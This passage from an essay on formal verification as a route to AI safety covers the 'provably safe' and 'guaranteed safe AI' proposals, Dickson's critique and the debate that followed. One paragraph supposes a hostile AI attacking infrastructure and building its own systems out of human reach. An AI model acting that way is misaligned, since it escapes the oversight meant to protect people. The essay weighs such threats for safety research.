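Some researchers hope to extend such proofs from small components to AI as a whole. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people can control very powerful AI only if they build systems with proofs of safety. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within the model. For a gate, the corresponding parts are the facts about users and files, the policy, and the soundness proof.

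Tegmark described one route in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to extract the algorithm as Python code, and proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly. He called this a toy example. If extraction worked for a gate, one could deploy the proven code instead of the network.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the real world rarely fits into a set of symbolic rules. Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology lack the complete rule sets a proof needs, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees.

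In the discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models built on top of it. He also argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design systems to be verifiable. One commenter objected that engineers mostly rely on approximations found by experiment, and that someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not work out how water freezes under pressure.

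Another commenter argued that proving a program behaves as intended, even under attack, is an extension of current methods, but proving that it will never harm anything else is much harder. For example, a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Ruling this out would require describing every system the program could affect. The commenter expected the same problem to be far worse for a claim that a piece of synthetic DNA is harmless.

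Omohundro then described the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. That means software without security holes, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and trusted checkers that accept an untrusted AI's designs only if the designs come with proofs. The critic who had asked about this agreed it could be a useful supplement, but noted that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of reach. Omohundro conceded hidden AI systems could be a huge problem.

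In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker similarly supports using AI to write verified software but rejects the idea that this can replace work on AI safety. The speaker believes that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive, and that proofs about biology would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

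Omohundro wrote in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which he thought would make safety applications possible. The proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries support this view for software and strengthen the case for his narrower goal. Dickson's objection is about the model a proof starts from. The Signal proofs start from a definition of the Arm processor, and Claude's proofs start from a model of RISC-V and Linux. People designed those systems and could write down how they are supposed to behave. No comparable model exists for a human body or a society, and writing proofs faster doesn't produce one.
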